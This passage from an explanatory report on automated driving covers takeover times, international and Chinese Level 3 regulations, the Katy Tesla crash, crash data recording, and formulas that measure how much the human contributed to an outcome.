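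Researchers usually measure *takeover time* from the request until the driver first deliberately steers, brakes or presses a button to switch off the automation. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The mean across all experimental conditions was about 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

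Much of this spread has identifiable causes. People took longer to respond if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That last result suggests the average times are too low for ordinary driving, since the owner of a reliable Level 3 car might go for weeks without a request that mattered.

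When designers set a time limit for taking over, the slowest drivers matter more than the average driver. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume driving at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. With no other task, they took 2 to 26 seconds, with a median of about 4.6. When they had been reading, they took 3 to 21 seconds, with a median of about 6.1. Some drivers probably chose to respond slowly because they knew there was no hurry. Still, a ten-second limit would have suited the typical driver in this experiment, but the car would have started braking while the slowest were still preparing to take over.

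Drivers who respond quickly don't necessarily respond well. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner and generally drove worse. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2016), in *Is Take-Over Time All That Matters?*, found that distracted drivers put their hands back on the wheel almost as quickly as other drivers, but kept to their lane less well afterwards. Reaching for the wheel seems to be close to a reflex, so it is weak evidence that the driver has understood the traffic.

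Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) followed this process further in *Transitioning to Manual Driving Requires Additional Time After Automation Deactivation*. Most of their heavily distracted drivers switched the automation off within about 8 seconds of the request, but did not look at the mirror and the speedometer until 12 to 15 seconds after it. At 120 km/h a car travels 400 to 500 metres in that time. For the last four seconds or more, they were driving without having checked their speed or what was behind them.

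Steering takes even longer to settle. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed back control. At motorway speed, a car travels more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers may still be safe during those seconds, because slightly uneven steering rarely causes a crash on an empty road. It would matter more in a narrowed lane at roadworks, which is one of the places where a takeover request is likely.

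Most of this research took place in simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody and participants know they are being studied. Few of the experiments gave drivers a situation as confusing as the alarms that the 737 MAX crews faced. The results are therefore more useful for showing which conditions slow people down than for setting a takeover time that every driver can meet.

The way Regulation 157 ends a takeover has a weakness. When a driver puts a hand on the wheel and looks towards the road, they are only starting to return to driving. A manufacturer that switched off its support at that moment would comply with the regulation, although its own tests would probably show that many drivers were not ready. Fading out the steering support over the next ten seconds would be safer, and the regulation already permits it.

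### The global regulation of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international rules for cars that can drive with nobody ready to take over (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules also cover systems that rely on a person to take over. The rules exist in two versions because some countries approve each vehicle type before sale, while others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

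The version for countries that approve vehicles, Regulation 185, was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified its member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object.

The new rules take a different approach from Regulation 157. According to minutes collected in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the Forum that the drafts depend less on strict tests with pass marks than on the manufacturer's system for managing safety, its *safety case* and its monitoring of cars on the road. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will operate.

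Requiring manufacturers to argue for their designs could produce better takeovers. A fixed ten-second allowance gives drivers no more time at 130 km/h in rain than at 50 km/h in a traffic jam, but reviewers can ask a manufacturer why its drivers don't need longer. How well this works depends on the reviewers. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, supports the framework but warned the US regulator that safety cases could become a documentation exercise without independent review.

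It raised a similar problem about the required level of safety. Under the rules, a system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Nobody can compare a car with this hypothetical driver until the regulator decides what to measure. For a takeover, the regulator would have to decide whether the careful driver was already driving before the request or has just looked up from a book.

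The drafters have also been working on non-binding guidance for what should happen when the person does not respond. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (April 2026) proposed that systems with and without a human fallback should both aim to stop in a safe and legal place after leaving their operational design domain. A related proposal, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the expected result as a full stop with the parking brake on, but lets manufacturers choose how the car gets there.

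More changes are likely. In November, China, the United States, the European Union and four other members asked the Forum to authorise a second phase of work, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a list of rules updated through that month. They plan to draft the last amendments by January 2029.

### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China published more detailed requirements in GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, new models must comply from 1 July 2027 and all models from 1 July 2028.

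Its main difference from Regulation 157 concerns where the car stops.

| | UN Regulation 157 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the person | Two signs of availability within 30 seconds | The system must monitor the driver's ability to take over |
| Changing lanes to stop | Compulsory only for systems that work above 60 km/h | Every Level 3 system must be capable of it |
| Stopping place | The lowest-risk place achievable, including the car's own lane | The roadside, clear of traffic; the car's own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe |
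| Using the system again | After restarting the vehicle | After restarting the vehicle |

The Chinese rule addresses the danger of a stationary car on a fast road by requiring the car to pull over when the driver fails to take control. The February draft already included this requirement, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026). The better a car is at reaching the roadside by itself, the less it matters whether the driver takes over in time.

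Manufacturers will have to explain the system's limits and how the user's role changes, both in the manual and on either their websites or the car's screen. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) adds that outside organisations will test the systems on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Manufacturers must also keep a safety file for each model. AutoLab, in *L3强制国标来了，每次“脱手”将由厂商买单？* (2026), considers this the most important change, because the company has to update the file whenever it changes the software, even years after selling the car.

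The government's summary of the standard, in 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), lists technical requirements and does not divide liability between carmaker and driver. A widely repeated description of the standard, given in the same article by the car-industry researcher Ji Xuehong, should therefore be treated with caution. In that description, the carmaker is responsible for crashes the vehicle causes within its operating range, and the driver becomes responsible after ignoring a takeover request for ten seconds. That rule would also be strange, because when the ten seconds run out, the system is still driving and is about to perform a manoeuvre that the manufacturer designed. The driver would become responsible for the stage in which they do the least.

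The overall sequence is no longer controversial among engineers. An international standard for motorway systems, published in March (ISO, 2026), also requires the car to request a takeover before disengaging and to keep driving for a time after the request.

### Where Level 3 cars are in use

Few people have used a Level 3 system. In 2021, Honda leased 100 Legend saloons in Japan with a Level 3 system for use in traffic jams. Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, and BMW followed in Germany in 2024. Mercedes then left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class introduced in January 2026. Ford plans to offer its first "eyes-off" system in 2028, according to a headline in *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (Shepardson, 2026).

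China approved its first two Level 3 models for limited trials in December 2025. The Chinese news site 环球网 describes the conditions for their use. The Beijing model, the Arcfox Alpha S, can drive itself at up to 80 km/h in a single lane of certain expressways. Changan's Chongqing model can drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams. Drivers may look away from the road, but they may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or undo the belt. If they break one of these rules, the car issues a takeover request.

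Both cars have backup equipment in case something breaks. Changan duplicated seven functions, including steering, braking and power, so that if the main controller fails, a second one can slow the car and park it. The Arcfox has 34 sensors, including three lidars, which measure distance with laser light. This equipment helps explain why Level 3 is expensive, since a Level 2 car can rely on the driver as its backup.

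Private individuals could not own either car when the trials began. The companies in the trial run the vehicles, and members of the public can book rides. The person behind the wheel therefore works under a company's supervision and presumably has some training, much like an airline pilot. Good results from these trials would be weak evidence about takeovers by ordinary owners, who decide for themselves whether to drive when tired or distracted.

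Level 3 speeds may soon rise. AutoLab reports that another car, the Xiangjie G9, was the first to receive a licence for Level 3 road tests at 120 km/h in Beijing. 蔺 (2026) reports in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* that Ji forecast Level 3 would reach a large scale between the second half of 2026 and 2027. 刘 reports that in late November 2026 a lawyer at the carmaker Geely told a panel that every system on sale to Chinese consumers was still Level 2 or below.

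### An almost empty crash record

Accident investigators do not appear to have published a report on any crash in which a Level 3 system was engaged. The Geely lawyer mentioned accidents caused by late takeover requests but did not name any. The other recent Chinese cases the panel discussed all involved systems at Level 2 or below.

This absence of deaths is weak evidence of safety because the cars have covered so little distance. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below one death per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average for all driving, Level 3 cars would need about 300 million miles without a death. Motorways are safer than the average road, so a fair comparison would require even more miles. Those miles would also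 have to include the speeds and weather in which takeovers are difficult, but most Level 3 driving so far has been in slow traffic.

Companies in the United States have to report certain crashes involving automated systems, but Consumer Reports points out that crash counts mean little without the number of miles the systems drove. The organisation also wants each report to state whether the system had asked the person to intervene or had begun to stop by itself.

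What the car records about the handover matters especially for Level 3, because it determines whether investigators can detect crashes that happen just after the driver takes over. If a driver takes over after three seconds and crashes two seconds later, a simple record will show that a person was in control. Officials could then count the crash as an ordinary one, and the statistics would omit the type of accident that critics of Level 3 fear most.

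None of this is evidence that Level 3 is dangerous. Regulators approved the early systems for slow traffic on simple roads, and collisions in traffic jams are rarely fatal. We would expect an empty record from a safe system used within narrow limits, but also from a flawed system that few people had used.

### A clear boundary and an unprepared person

Level 3's strength is that it spares drivers the long supervision that Bainbridge thought people could not sustain. The designer can no longer rely on the driver's attention as an unstated safeguard. The system must detect a stopped car and brake for it. If it fails and the driver was reading, the reading does not explain the crash, because the system allowed the driver to read.

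The boundary is also simple enough for a driver to understand and remember. Before the request, the system drives and the person has to remain available. BlueCruise's hands-free mode was more confusing because drivers could let go of the wheel but still had to supervise.

The objection to Level 3 is that people have to take over when they are least prepared. A takeover request is more likely in roadworks or bad weather than on a clear, dry road, so the driver has to handle harder conditions after a period of not driving. The driver may also be unaware of what is around the car, because Level 3, unlike Level 2, doesn't require them to watch the road.

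This objection is strongest if a safe outcome depends on the driver's response, and much weaker if the car can always slow down, leave the traffic and stop without help. In that case, a driver who feels unready can let the ten seconds pass, and the worst result is a delay at the roadside. The 2023 United Nations rule only partly ensures this, because it allows the car to stop in a live lane. China's standard comes closer, although a severe failure can still leave the car in the lane.

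Even a perfect stopping manoeuvre would not protect a driver who takes over too quickly. Someone startled by an alarm may grab the wheel after two seconds, satisfy the attention check and steer into a lane they have not looked at, even though the system was driving safely. Drivers need to know that they can wait, which is not obvious when the warning grows louder and shakes the seat. An escalating alarm is a sensible way to wake a sleeping driver, but it puts pressure on one who is already awake to act before they understand the situation.

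Manufacturers could make takeovers safer by telling drivers what prompted the request and how many seconds they have to take over, and by keeping some driver assistance on until the driver has checked the mirrors. They could also measure how people drive in the 30 seconds after a takeover, not only how fast they respond to the request.

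## Overrides, late disengagements and the record of who had control

When a driver takes over shortly before a crash, investigators have to work out from the car's data what the driver and the system were each doing. They need to know more than whether the system was on, because it can be in at least three states. An *engaged* system controls everything it is designed to control. In an *override*, the driver's input prevails, but the system may keep doing part of the driving. After a *disengagement*, the system controls nothing until the driver or the software turns it on again.

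### What the pedals and the steering wheel do

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists three ways for a driver to disengage the system: pressing the brake, steering by hand and pressing a button on the steering wheel. Pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster while the software keeps steering, and the manual suggests a light press to help the system proceed at a stop sign or traffic light.

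Turning the wheel by hand can end automated steering in a Tesla, but according to the NTSB, Ford's BlueCruise in hands-free mode stays on while the driver steers, as long as the car remains in its lane.

The software can also disengage without a command from the driver. FSD does so if a door opens, a camera becomes obscured, the driver ignores repeated warnings or automatic emergency braking activates.

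In September 2026 Tesla announced software that can also take control from a person. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reports that FSD can turn itself on while a person is driving if a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough. Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026) describes second-hand how the controls behave during such a manoeuvre.

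| Driver's input | While FSD is driving normally | While FSD is avoiding a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The car speeds up and FSD keeps steering | No effect |
| Brake | FSD disengages | The car slows more, but the manoeuvre continues |
| Steering wheel | FSD disengages | Only forceful steering ends the manoeuvre |

The second set of rules exists because a startled driver might otherwise cancel the swerve by reflex. But it means that pressing the brake can have two different effects, like pushing the A300's control column, and a driver will encounter the rarer one only in an emergency.

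### Accidental handovers

Drivers sometimes disengage a system without meaning to. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American drivers who had owned a car with driver assistance for at least six months. One said most of his handovers were accidental, because he tapped the brake by reflex when entering a corner. He also had to keep some pressure on the steering wheel to show that he was there, and if he flinched and gripped it, he took control. Another said barely touching the brake pedal was enough to disengage the system.

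Others described the system giving up control. One woman said it "dumps me out of autopilot" when things become slightly confusing, and a man's car handed back control in heavy traffic on a six-lane road. A third driver found handovers predictable because they happened only when the system lacked the input it needed.

These interviews show that accidental handovers happen, but not how often. Thirteen of the 16 drivers were men, and 12 drove Teslas, many with test versions of FSD that Tesla has since replaced. Perry and Ammari had no vehicle data to check most of the stories against, and they warn that people may misremember such events.

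An accidental disengagement can cause mode confusion if the driver misses the signal. A simple log would record it the same way as a deliberate takeover. Tesla's new software may turn FSD back on if it classifies the disengagement as accidental. That could prevent some crashes, but if the software infers the driver's intent wrongly, it would take control from a driver who meant to take over.

### The crash in Katy, Texas

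Shortly after 8 pm on 19 June 2026, a 44-year-old man was delivering food in a 2025 Tesla Model 3 in Katy, a suburb of Houston. FSD had driven him to several delivery addresses without trouble, according to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). As the car approached a stop sign, he pressed the accelerator and took the car through the junction. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* notes that many FSD users do this because they find the system's full stops slow.

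FOX 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* uses court records to describe the next few seconds. FSD switched on the left indicator and the steering wheel began to turn left, towards a side street. The driver pressed the accelerator, and the wheel began to turn right. The car carried on along Rose Hollow Lane, and the pedal reached 100% within six seconds. At the end of the road, where drivers have to turn right, the car went straight on. It hit a kerb at 73 mph, left the ground and crashed through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila, 76.

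TechSpot, citing the arrest affidavit, reports that the driver did not touch the brake in the final minute. Investigators found no mechanical fault. The driver said that FSD had been on and that he had "passed out". Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs.

Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote three days after the crash that the driver "manually overrode self-driving" by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. Using data recovered from the car, the NTSB agreed about the pedal in its preliminary notice of 15 July, and also wrote that the driver had FSD engaged "at the time of the crash". The driver's claim that the system was on is therefore compatible with Tesla's claim that he overrode it.

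Several news reports described the override as a disengagement. Transport Topics' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas* (2026) paraphrased Elluswamy as saying that the system "wasn't engaged", and printed his actual post directly below. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026) said the NTSB had found that the acceleration disabled FSD, but that finding is not in the NTSB's notice. The headline of Condon's Associated Press report *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (2026) said that a human was steering the car, but the notice does not identify who or what was steering.

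The most important gap in the published facts is whether the driver or the car turned the steering wheel to the right. If the driver turned it by hand, he disengaged FSD under the rules in Tesla's manual, and from then on he was both steering and accelerating. If the car's motor turned it, perhaps because the car was now going too fast for the left turn, FSD was still steering but no longer controlled the car's speed. The angle of the steering wheel is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an investigator needs the force that the driver applied to the wheel and the steering angle that the software requested.

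The data also don't show why he pressed the pedal. Prosecutors, who have charged him with manslaughter, point to searches on his phone such as "Tesla fsd too timid" as evidence that he wanted the car to go faster. Electrek thinks he panicked and hit the wrong pedal. He says he lost consciousness, which also fits with the pedal being held down until after the impact, although the tests found no medical cause. The recording from the driver-monitoring camera might help, but neither Tesla nor the NTSB has published what it shows.

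Whatever the reason, the arbiter accepted full acceleration on a street with a 30 mph limit. Drivers occasionally need full power to escape danger, so a car that always blocked it would create other risks. But software that can detect a speed limit and a distracted driver could at least require a second, deliberate action before allowing a speed more than twice the limit. The new collision-avoidance feature would probably not have helped because, according to Gear Live, it works only on divided roads.

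Covering Katy News was only partly right to call the NTSB's notice independent confirmation of Tesla's statement. The agency made its own finding, but the data came from Tesla's car, and Tesla is a party to the investigation. Avila's family is suing the driver and Tesla, and its lawyers want what they call the collision snapshot, data that the car sends to Tesla's servers, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). They have some reason to insist on it, because Electrek reports that Tesla at first told the plaintiffs in an earlier Florida case that the crash data did not exist.

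The NTSB does not appear to have published any further findings by early December 2026. It expected to need 12 to 24 months from June to determine the probable cause, so its final report is due between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

### Disengaging just before impact

Some systems disengage so late that the driver has no useful time to act. In June 2022 NHTSA reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. At 70 mph, a car travels about 31 metres in a second. Investigators who asked only who had control at the moment of impact would name the driver in many such crashes.

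NHTSA's finding does not establish a motive for late disengagements, though many people suspect that manufacturers design systems to switch off just in time to shift the blame. One driver whom Perry and Ammari interviewed had read about such cases and worried about them. There are more ordinary explanations. Automatic emergency braking had activated in about half of the crashes. In today's Teslas, that alone disengages FSD, and if Autopilot followed a similar rule, a late disengagement would be a side effect of emergency braking. A driver who brakes at the last moment also disengages the system.

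The finding does not show that the drivers were blameless either. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for about eight seconds on average before impact, and the drivers had a duty to watch for it. A late disengagement is poor evidence against either party because it shows little about what they did while they could still have prevented the crash.

NHTSA's crash-reporting rule, Standing General Order 2021-01, avoids the problem by requiring manufacturers to report a qualifying crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This includes crashes where the system disengaged or the driver overrode it during those 30 seconds, so the Katy crash is reportable whether or not the driver's steering disengaged FSD.

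The third amended version of the order took effect on 16 June 2025. Under it, manufacturers must report a crash involving a Level 2 system within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The order no longer requires reports of Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

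Any fixed window will include some crashes unrelated to automation, such as when a driver turns the system off, leaves the motorway and hits a parked car 25 seconds later. It will also miss some related ones, since drivers' steering can take more than 30 seconds to settle after a handover. Thirty seconds is a reasonable compromise for deciding which crashes to examine, but it does not determine who was responsible, and filing a report is not an admission of fault by the manufacturer.

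### What the car records, and who can read it

American regulations set standards for the *event data recorder*, which is usually part of the module that controls the airbags. The recorder saves a few seconds of data when it senses a crash. The regulations do not require a record of what a Level 2 system was doing, so each manufacturer decides what to save. The NTSB's investigation of the two Ford crashes gives an unusually complete account of what Ford chose to save.

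| Source in the Ford | Main contents | Period and rate | Who obtained the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed, pedals, steering angle, emergency braking status | 5 seconds before impact, 5 or 10 readings a second | Police |
| Driver-monitoring module | Direction of gaze, attention estimate, one photograph | 5 seconds before and 1 after, 5 readings a second | Ford, using a tool that is not on sale |
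| BlueCruise module | Mode, detected obstacles, warnings, small images of the road | 2 seconds before and 3.8 after, 5 readings a second | Ford |
| First telematics programme | Speed, location, mode, alerts | Continuous on approved highways, 1 reading a second | Ford, by wireless transmission |
| Second telematics programme | Eyes on or off the road, alerts | Only when a monitoring value changes | Ford, by wireless transmission |

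*Telematics* is data that the car sends to the manufacturer while it is in use. It covers a longer period than the other sources, but it can stop before a crash. In San Antonio, the first programme's data ended five and a half minutes before the crash. In Philadelphia, that programme recorded none of the trip. The second programme, which covers only a random selection of cars, ended 6 seconds before one crash and 23 seconds before the other. It also did not distinguish between mode changes made by the driver and those made by the system, so investigators could not use it to tell which of them had initiated a handover.

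The BlueCruise module saves only the last two seconds before impact. If BlueCruise disengaged three seconds before a crash, the module would show it as off throughout. The driver-monitoring module records only while BlueCruise is engaged, so after a late disengagement it might save nothing about where the driver had been looking. These limits caused no problem in the two Ford crashes, because the system stayed on until impact, but they would matter most in cases where it is disputed who had control.

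Recorders can also fail. In San Antonio the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power, so investigators never learned whether any sensor had detected the stopped Honda. In Philadelphia the module recorded "Override" once, 0.2 seconds after impact. Someone who read only the last entries could conclude that the driver had overridden the system, although no entry from before the crash showed an override.

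Level 3 cars approved under UN Regulation 157 need an additional recorder, the *data storage system for automated driving*. It records events instead of continuous measurements, including every system activation and deactivation, takeover request and minimal risk manoeuvre. It also records the cause of a disengagement, such as the driver's steering or braking, which Ford's second telematics programme did not. But it gives times only to the nearest second or so. If a log shows a takeover request in one second and manual steering in the next, the driver might have had almost two seconds to respond or almost none.

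Under a 2015 US law, the data in an event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. That right is of limited use if the important data are in another module that only the manufacturer can decode. Of the 16 drivers Perry and Ammari interviewed, only one shared her Tesla's logs with them, and she could get them because California's privacy law let her request them. The driver in Katy allowed the authorities to download his car's data, but the victim's lawyers still had to seek the data themselves.

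### What the Ford investigation found about missing data

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when its staff noticed a post by the driver on an online forum for Mach-E owners, and reported it to NHTSA the next day. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, a month after it happened. Ford's telematics did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying, so the company had no automatic way of knowing there was anything to report.

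The federal order has a serious weakness because its reporting deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of a crash. A company whose cars report every airbag deployment will file more reports than one that learns of crashes from police and internet forums, even if the first company's system is safer. The NTSB found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information, and it concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

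The emergency-call function in the Philadelphia car started a call about two seconds after impact and completed it about seven minutes later, but investigators could not confirm that the city's emergency services received it. The call contained no information about BlueCruise. Ford leaves the emergency-call function off by default.

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. It also wants these cars to record whether the system was available and engaged, whether it blocked an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. The agency found that this information is currently inconsistent and often unavailable to local police, investigators, regulators and even the carmakers. For example, the police in San Antonio could read the airbag module themselves but needed other sources to check the driver's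 statement that BlueCruise had been on.

### What a record needs to contain

To settle who had control, a record needs at least five things:

- **The mode of each function over time.** Steering and speed need separate entries, since a driver can override one and leave the other automated. Each change needs a cause.
- **The inputs from both sides.** These are the driver's force on the wheel and use of the pedals, and the steering, braking and acceleration that the software requested.
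- **The alerts the driver received.** In Philadelphia the Ford's module recorded the software's late request for a collision warning, but not whether the car delivered it.
- **An estimate of the driver's attention.** The record should include the direction of the driver's gaze as well as the system's own rating of attention, which was misleading in San Antonio.
- **A common clock.** The Philadelphia police put the crash at 3:20 am, while the car's data put it at 3:16. Investigators also had to match the times in the telematics to those in the driver-monitoring module.

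In an invented example, a Level 2 car is travelling at 100 km/h when its software misreads a worn lane marking and steers towards a barrier on the left.

| Seconds before impact | System | Software's steering | Driver's input | Alert | Driver's gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | On | Straight | None | None | Road |
| 4.0 | On | Left | None | None | Screen |
| 2.5 | On | Left | None | Chime | Screen |
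| 1.5 | On | Left | Steers right | Chime | Road |
| 1.0 | Off, because the driver steered | None | Steers right and brakes | None | Road |
| 0 | Off | None | Brakes | None | Road |

With the full log, an investigator can say that the software made the original error and gave the driver 2.5 seconds of warning, or about 69 metres. The driver was looking at a screen when the error began but responded one second after the chime. The software and the driver both contributed to the crash, though the driver's last actions were sensible.

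If the record contained only the system's state at impact, it would show a person driving into a barrier. Without the software's steering commands, an investigator could not rule out that the driver had steered left. Without the driver's inputs or the cause of the disengagement, the system would appear to have shut itself off one second before impact. Without the alerts, the driver might seem to have ignored the danger for 2.5 seconds, although the car had given no warning for most of that time. Without the gaze data, an investigator could not tell a distracted driver from one who had watched the car drift and trusted it to correct itself.

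A clock error could be even more misleading, because the record would look complete. If the clock in the module that logs alerts were two seconds behind the others, the module would log the chime at 4.5 seconds before impact, and the driver would seem to have taken three seconds to respond instead of one. If the clock were two seconds ahead, the chime would appear to sound after the driver had taken over.

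The record also has to go back far enough to include the critical change. In Katy that change came up to six seconds before the car reached the house, so a five-second recording might have begun with the accelerator already down and the left turn already abandoned. A thirty-second recording would match NHTSA's reporting window and cover most of the takeovers researchers have measured. Longer recordings of drivers' faces and movements intrude on their privacy, but a car can continually overwrite the data and save it only after a crash.

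## Calculating how much the person contributed to the outcome

Even a complete log of a crash does not show how much the driver and the software each contributed to it. Researchers have proposed several formulas for calculating these contributions. All of them measure causal responsibility, but they use different definitions of "making a difference" to the outcome and can produce very different results for the same crash.

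### The ResQu model

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure the human's contribution by how unpredictable the outcome remains once we know everything the automation did. A driver's contribution ranges from zero, when we can always predict what the car will do from the software's actions, to 100 percent, when those actions don't help us predict it at all.

Their measure uses *entropy*, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

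H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human's share as

Resp(Z) = H(Z/Y₁…Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

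Z is the action that the human and the automation produce together, such as braking or not braking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the automation's measurements, Yₐ is its assessment of the situation, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The slash inside the brackets means "given", so the formula takes the uncertainty about Z that remains once we know the Y values and divides it by the total uncertainty about Z. The result lies between 0 and 1.

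They applied the model to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. When the automation was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and both weighed mistakes in the same way, a rational operator's share fell below 20%. When it was three times as good, the share was close to zero. The share was the same whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only veto it, although the model leaves out the time an operator needs to do either.

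### An arbiter that gives the person control one time in ten

Suppose a human and an automatic system each choose at random between braking and not braking, with equal probability and without influencing each other. An arbiter then gives the human control with probability q. The total uncertainty about the outcome is 1 bit. When the automation has control, its choice settles the outcome and no uncertainty remains. When the human has control, the automation's choice tells us nothing and the full bit remains. The human's average share is therefore

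Resp(Z) = [q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0] / 1 = q

If q is 0.1, the share is 10%.

This calculation treats the arbiter's decision as part of the automation. An analyst who knew which action the automation preferred, but not who had control, would have about 0.29 bits of uncertainty and would put the human's share at 29%. The extra 19 percentage points come from the arbiter's unpredictability, not from the human. Anyone using the formula for a real car therefore needs a record of the arbiter's decisions as well as the automation's commands.

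The average also gives little information about any particular event. In 1,000 events, the human has control about 100 times and alone chooses the action each time. In the other 900 or so, the human's choice has no effect. The human never contributes 10% to a single event, so it would be wrong to tell a court that the driver contributed 10% to one crash.

Suppose the human has only one possible action, perhaps because there is no time to brake. The human's behaviour is then completely predictable, so the share is zero for any q below 1. This describes the last second before many crashes well. But the formula also gives zero for a driver who could brake and never does, because that behaviour is just as predictable.

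One way to tell these two drivers apart is to compare the driver's actual share with the share an ideal driver would have in the same car. If both are near zero, the design left the driver with no influence. If only the actual share is near zero, the driver had influence and did not use it.

### Tests with people

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, made such a comparison in the laboratory. Sixty students acted as quality inspectors, deciding from the length of a rectangle whether an item was intact or defective. A classification system showed a red or green signal for each item. Each student worked with two systems, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers made the rectangles harder to tell apart for half the students. Each student did 50 practice trials with each system, and the researchers used the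 next 50 to calculate how much of the student's decisions could not be predicted from the signal.

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with two versions of the better system. One version was unchanged. The other almost never missed a defective item but gave a red signal for 65% of the intact ones.

| Task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
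| Hard | Weaker | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Better | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weaker | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Better | 47% | 60% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Better | 12% | 43% |
| Hard (second experiment) | Better, with many false alarms | 73% | 85% |

The correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, but it comes from only six averages. It shows that the model put the conditions in nearly the right order, but doesn't establish that its percentages were accurate. The model's predictions were furthest off when the system was much better than the person. In that case, students relied on their own judgment almost four times as much as the model predicted, because they overestimated their ability. They would have been more accurate if they had simply followed the signal.

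The system in the last row could distinguish defective items from intact ones as well as before, but its designers had given it a different threshold. Its red signal was now right only about half the time, so the students had to make most of the decisions themselves. The designer of an arbiter can likewise shift causal responsibility to the user by changing only the threshold, with the same sensors.

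These students had up to 30 seconds to look at each rectangle, far longer than most drivers get in an emergency. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that the model leaves out time pressure and assumes that learning and fatigue do not change people's behaviour. Both are serious limits when the model is applied to a driver whose attention fades over a long trip. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), which demonstrates the model, is also a proof of concept rather than a study of a system in everyday use.

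### Judging a single event

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that nobody can calculate the average share from one event, because one event is not enough to determine the probabilities. They set the human's contribution to zero if the system dictated the action, as when a car brakes in an emergency without the driver. If the human chose the action, they calculate how much of the information behind the choice came from the human's own observation, and how reasonable the choice was.

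In their example, an alarm is designed to detect a condition that is present in 20% of cases. The alarm sounds, and on that evidence alone the probability that the condition is present is 72%. The operator's own observation would by itself put the probability at 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The operator ignores the alarm, but the condition turns out to have been present.

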